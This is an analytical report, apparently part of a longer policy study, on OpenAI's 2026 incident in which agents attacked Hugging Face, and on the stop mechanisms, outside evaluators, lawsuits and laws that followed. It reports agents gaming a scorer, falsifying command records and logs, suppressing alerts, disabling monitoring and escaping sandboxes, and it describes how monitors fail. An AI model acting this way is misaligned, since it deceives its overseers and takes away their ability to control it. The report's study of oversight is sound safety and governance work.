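OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three reviewers worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, writes in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. The most common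 reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, or more than 200 for each day on site. Three people could not have read them all closely, so they presumably relied on AI agents for much of the reading. Greenblatt mentions a "sweep" for attempts to deceive humans, which found only rare cases. An automated search can cover every transcript, but it may miss behaviour that nobody has told it to look for. If the model doing the reading has the same blind spots as the model under review, its review is not an independent check.

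The agents had also tried to falsify the records. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases the reviewers saw were obvious tests of this method. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the reviewers did not see them change the source of the transcripts. Auditors of AI agents therefore need records that the agents cannot access. This problem has no close parallel in the aviation cases, because aircraft parts such as door plugs cannot alter maintenance records.

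OpenAI did not pay for the review, and the reviewers say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and they looked almost entirely at one week. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did that week, but not its account of the warnings in May and June. The details about the warnings are embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe, but OpenAI may have left out others.

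METR has since called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers.

### The pauses that followed

After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored each kind of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and later said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

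The same post introduced a new rule for the most serious alerts. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that many of the NRC's staff applied at Davis-Besse. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

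On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

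Detection time had fallen from days or weeks to minutes, and the decision was now the slowest step. If the alert was serious enough for the August rule to apply, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. They seem to have mistaken the failure of the automatic stop for a sign that no stop was necessary, despite the alert.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It was the second such pause in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October without an internet connection.

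On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that it held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

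These halts were costly, so they are better evidence of willingness to stop than a written policy would be. But in each case the company chose to halt its own work, so none of the halts shows that anyone had the authority to stop the work against the company's wishes.

### The controls OpenAI described in November

OpenAI set out its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, in sandboxes surrounded by several other barriers. It also monitors these models in most settings, including whenever they are used internally with tools. Monitoring matters more after training, because OpenAI's staff may then give a model access to the internet, the company's code and its messaging system. Each move to a new stage requires a safety review, and OpenAI wants training runs to have safety cases.

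OpenAI's *Control Room* confirms that the stop mechanism, also called Control Room, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job has an identification number, and each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone has stopped the job, the software rejects its requests. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects all requests, much as a reactor's control rods fall when the current to their magnets is cut.

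OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers often change the code of individual jobs. A stop therefore doesn't depend on whether a researcher wrote the job's code correctly. OpenAI says it also continuously searches for models started outside the system.

A 35-second stop would have made little difference on 20 September if staff had still taken two and a half hours to decide. Stopping the run would take much less time if the monitor triggered the stop automatically, as OpenAI says it can for serious alerts. With an alert after 15 minutes, the run would have ended in less than 16 minutes. But OpenAI had expected an automatic stop in September too, so the link between the monitor and Control Room needs regular testing.

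Control Room also stops only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of a research job may keep running after the model stops. In July, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. A halt at OpenAI would have cut off new commands, but the program would have stayed on the servers until someone removed it.

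The arrangement also depends on the monitor raising an alert. OpenAI acknowledges that a model is easier to monitor if it states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Control Room does not run without permission, which protects against its own failure but not against a monitor that fails to raise an alert.

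### What anyone outside OpenAI has tested

These controls have had very little outside testing. METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's fixes. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often staff have used it or how many stops followed false alarms.

Some of OpenAI's own tests look demanding. The company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. Its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, discusses what they found under headings on escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new routes to the internet and communicating between isolated tasks. A company that publishes such findings is at least looking for faults in its defences, as Haddon-Cave wanted people writing safety cases to do. But OpenAI also decides which attacks to try and when the defences are good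 enough.

OpenAI's other main method is to replay past incidents with new safeguards in place. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. In another case, OpenAI had told a model to post its results only on an internal messaging system, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website. When OpenAI replayed a small set of such situations with a new monitor, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity.

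Replaying an incident is useful, and a nuclear operator cannot repeat an accident so easily. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with the July incident in mind, so replaying that incident is an easy test. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks and audits of current activity as tests. These could reveal more if an outsider designed them and OpenAI's staff didn't know when to expect them. Paging the security team doesn't guarantee that anything will be stopped. In June the on-call staff received an alert and advised against a stop.

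### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. No court has ruled on the claims. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading.

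The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The penalties would be trivial for a company of this size unless the court counted very many violations, so an order to change its practices would probably matter more.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the July attack and to the company's stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports a similar reply.

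Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 cyberattacks. The count is hard to interpret, as is the NRC's count of shutdown orders. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so punishing companies for the number alone would give them a reason to look less carefully.

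Bonta's office also says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to compel OpenAI to produce records from May and June, which METR and Redwood did not review.

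## What AI auditors, evaluators and regulators may see and stop

Outsiders usually need an AI company's permission to check it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading AI companies host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Both companies have since signed agreements with evaluators, but on very different terms. Most government rules for these companies require disclosure but give nobody the power to halt a model.

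### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes their access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic is wary of sharing architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them.

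Outside those categories, Anthropic's staff may tell the METR team whatever they would tell a colleague working on the same risks. An evaluator who can only request documents has to know which documents exist, but staff can mention problems that the evaluator had not thought to ask about.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The announced terms don't name anyone to settle such a dispute, so readers would know the two disagreed but couldn't tell who was right.

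Anthropic has a legitimate reason for some caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic compares METR's presence at the company to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. METR is there by invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the agency that employs them can restrict the bank's business.

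Money is less of a problem. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But Anthropic did choose METR, and in Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly under a reform that stopped factories from choosing their auditors as well as paying them.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

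Anthropic is also arranging evaluations with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend on it financially. Faculty seems unlikely to fully meet this condition while its owner is Anthropic's partner in a project of that size.

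### OpenAI's four assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
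- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI models, will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Both sides want a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
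- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

This goes beyond the outside testing that OpenAI described a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which focused on claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The new assessors can examine training data and intermediate versions of unreleased models. This is an improvement because a model can do harm before its release, as the July attack showed.

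Apollo has explained its publication terms in the most detail. It will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

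Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can publish it. If they don't, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. OpenAI can decline, in which case Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against publishing a claim in case the engineer's memory is wrong, but it also lets OpenAI keep out of the report anything that an employee knows and the logs don't show.

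### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, say these terms fall far short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues and read those messages. She thinks conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

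Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager might reasonably decide to keep quiet. At Hamaoka, the fraud came to light because someone went to the regulator without asking the company.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, they were negotiating at all. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. They have a grievance, but they also know how such negotiations went. Their dismissal may make their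 former colleagues more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

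The critics are right about the promise. OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had described, the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why, and Anthropic had already shown that a company could offer more. Ahmad may also be right that the access is deep. METR can sample successive versions of a model from OpenAI's largest run and records of what the model did in training, and few outsiders have seen such material.

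The larger weakness is the choice of questions. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to examine internal incidents. An assessor who looked at only one training run would not learn why the on-call staff advised in June against stopping the evaluation whose agents later broke into Hugging Face.

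### What METR found at Anthropic

A METR report published on 5 November shows that an outside team with deep access can learn a lot but can do little with what it learns. METR studied whether Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. Such a speed-up could become dangerous if each model helped build a more capable one faster than people could check either.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and was separate from the embedded team's. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with important staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval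 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff who answered informal polls said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

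Access to unreleased models changed the result a little. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error. METR's access probably mattered more when it looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data, that might slow Anthropic down. METR saw no convincing evidence of any that would take effect within 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it received more information.

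Most readers cannot check this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and allowed METR to say only how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. In an earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* beyond what the report disclosed. The November subject was probably harder to publish because a competitor could use the details.

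ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made that argument. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He acknowledged that Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome news that its products were improving twice as fast.

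Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. He did not announce a slowdown, and METR had no power to require one.

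METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR also said that the August risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic kept inviting METR back after the May review, so it is evidently willing to host a reviewer who disagrees with it.

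However, these reviews were slow, and the August report was out of date by the time outsiders had finished judging it. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May and its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one new internal model in August or September and another in September or October.

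A finding can still have an effect if someone with more power acts on it. Some people responded to METR's report by calling for new laws, and Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Within Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

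### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI wants its training runs to have safety cases. In AI, people have mostly proposed safety cases for releases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, treats them as arguments for deploying a system. A safety case for a training run has to be made before the finished model exists to be tested, so it must rest largely on facts about the model's surroundings, such as whether the sandbox is secure, whether monitors would notice an escape and whether staff could stop the run in time. Engineers would also have to update the case as the model becomes more capable.

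Apollo's assessment shows what part of such an argument might look like. Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it to do so.
- It has not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts proves little. An assessor should therefore test the fourth claim first, preferably by trying to defeat the monitors.

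Two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and also found new vulnerabilities. These tests are closer to an inspection than to an audit of records. They are useful even if the company fixes every flaw, because they show how easily a skilled person could find one.

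OpenAI's own leaders are likely to decide whether a safety case is good enough. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or an appointee decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. If OpenAI uses the same procedure for training runs, the people who approve the safety case will also be the ones who want the model. Transluce will see some of the safety case documents but will have no power to reject a case. A British offshore regulator has that power, and an operator may not run an installation without an accepted safety case.

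### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic set itself a kind of operating limit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

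A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones may end up with the most advanced models, and the public may be no safer. A nuclear plant's owner doesn't face this problem in the same way, because shutting down one reactor doesn't make others more dangerous.

However, the new condition is much harder to check. An outsider with enough access could establish whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, but would need to know about competitors' unreleased models to judge whether Anthropic had a significant lead. The people making that judgement would also be under commercial pressure.

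Anthropic had revised the policy before. In the 2023 version, it promised to define the safeguards for each level of danger before it reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic released a model under its third level of safeguards without having published all the details it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to a later version. Anthropic also said that its current policy did define the dangerous abilities that would trigger the fourth level, but the original promise also covered the tests that would give early warning of those abilities.

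A company that weakens its pledge may be just as willing to stop as before. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August, six months after the change. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a limit that the company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. The owner of an American reactor, by contrast, needs the NRC's approval to change the reactor's technical specifications.

### Levels of assurance

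Readers of an AI audit need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

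The first level is current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally. The second requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

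Suppose a company claims that it monitors every training run. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read a description of the monitor and test it on one run. With more access, the auditor could compare the monitor's logs with the company's list of runs and interview the staff responsible. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to confirm that the list was complete, perhaps by accounting for all the company's computing power. OpenAI's responders had trouble producing such a list in July while trying to find every copy of a model.

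METR's position at Anthropic seems to have several features of the second level, while OpenAI's assessments are mostly too narrow to qualify. The November report also shows a problem with the scale. METR's confidence rested on evidence the public could not see, so readers who trusted METR had much better assurance than those who did not. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the full reports with company boards and, in some cases, with regulators. A regulator who had the full report could at least judge whether the redactions were fair.

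They also think audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, use automated tools to monitor fast-changing ones, and add a review after any serious incident or major release.

The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" to keep auditors honest. This non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if companies adopted the paper's ideas, but would also have to answer to the new body. The proposal would make audits more trustworthy, but it would not give auditors any power over a training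 run.

### The White House Accord and state laws

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI presented its four assessments as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord, without mentioning Altman's broader promise. If these assessments are enough, a company can satisfy the Accord by having assessors it selected examine questions it agreed to.

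American states have passed binding but narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, which may matter to staff at OpenAI who are not on an assessor's approved list. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

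New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's, which relies on disclosure.

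Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register might have helped expose the worst auditors, but it would not have changed who paid them.

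### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act goes further, in two parts. The first covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their working lives. Article 14 requires that a person be able to interrupt them, for example with a "stop" button that halts them in a safe state. Together, these rules come unusually close to covering the full sequence from fault to halt, but legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

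The second part covers the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the source code. Article 93 allows it to require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

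The Commission has real authority to stop a model, because it needs neither the company's consent nor staff in its offices. That authority is better suited to products on sale than to experiments, since the Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. An order to withdraw a model from sale would not have affected the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the framework it wrote for the European and Californian rules applies to models it has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

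The Commission would also be slow, because it would normally have to request information, evaluate the model and hear the company's answer before acting. That might take months, which could be acceptable for a model that gives dangerous advice to the public but not for agents that can take over a network in 13 hours.

The table compares the arrangements. A dash means that the point is unconfirmed.

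| Arrangement | What outsiders inspect | How often | Who pays | What becomes public | Can an outsider order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Embedded since October 2026 | METR's donors | METR's findings, without a veto but with narrow redactions | No |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research | The pace of progress and its causes | Once, over 11 weeks | METR's donors | Conclusions, with most of the best evidence removed | No |
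| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly subvert controls | Once, over four months | – | Two reports, with redactions | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Once, with a second assessment under discussion | METR's donors | – | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned | – | Nothing about internal-only models | No |
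| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | – | – | Some general findings | No |
| White House Accord | Internal controls | – | – | – | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Within 72 hours of learning of an incident | – | The developer's framework | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Documents, the model and its source code | When the Commission decides | Public funds, for the Commission's checks | Limited, because officials must protect trade secrets | Yes, for models on the EU market |

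A court could also order a halt. California has asked for an order changing OpenAI's practices, and a judge could in principle use one to restrict how the company trains and tests its models. Unlike the Commission, the judge could act on models that are not on sale, but judges usually grant such orders only after the state has shown that harm has occurred or is likely.

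## Which lessons carry over to AI systems

Several proposals for checking AI companies borrow openly from older industries. Falco and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, proposed independent audits of highly automated systems, with risk assessments before operation and audit trails during it. Manheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, proposed a permanent board to keep revising audit standards because they worried that fixed ones would soon be out of date. They drew parallels with aviation and nuclear energy. Brundage and colleagues also want AI auditors to adopt the best practices of more mature industries quickly. They answer the objection that AI companies have too many secrets to let auditors in by pointing out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists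 they hire to attack their computer systems.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, argues that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where layers of redundancy keep an occasional human error from becoming a disaster (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He thinks a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown. If he is right, AI companies have even more reason to be careful than nuclear operators do, but that doesn't show that the same methods would work for them.

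### Doubts about the comparison

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that engineers who try to apply safety-engineering methods to a highly capable AI system immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. Long draws on his experience as a doctoral student among safety-assurance researchers at York. Safety engineers begin by deciding which parts of the world belong to the system, then state the conditions in which it will operate. For a lift, the system might be the car, cables and motor, and the conditions would include a maximum load.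 The July attack illustrates the difficulty of applying these steps to AI, because an engineer who treated OpenAI's sandbox as the whole system would have left out Hugging Face's servers, where the agents did the damage.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a plan under which a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, or halt development. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and companies could carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge.

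Westover wants the United States to slow AI development now, and doubts that an auditor could recognise the right moment to do so later. Leveson made a similar complaint about safety cases in older industries. Wilkinson could answer her with accident data from the North Sea, but no comparable record exists for advanced AI.

The methods of aviation, nuclear power and finance rely on six conditions, which those industries meet only in part:

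- a measurable operating limit tied to harm
- a known safe state
- a design that stays fixed between checks
- monitors that can read the system
- staff able to judge what they see
- a stop power independent of revenue

### A limit that someone can measure

Engineers calculate a reactor's pressure limit from what the plant can withstand, and a gauge shows how close the reactor is to that limit. A bank's cap on order value is also closely tied to harm, because a larger mistaken order can lose more money.

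AI companies have no equivalent number for safety. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) contrasts safety with fairness, for which regulators have written some numerical tests. Under the American "four-fifths rule", for example, an employer may have to explain itself if it hires applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Much research on AI safety instead assumes that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

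Even a numerical test can fail to settle an argument. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer, using a different definition of fairness, replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. No company would cross a limit until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He did not say what the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

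Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores on a fixed sample of company code. The logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 more recently, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, and the recent figure corresponds to about 2.1.

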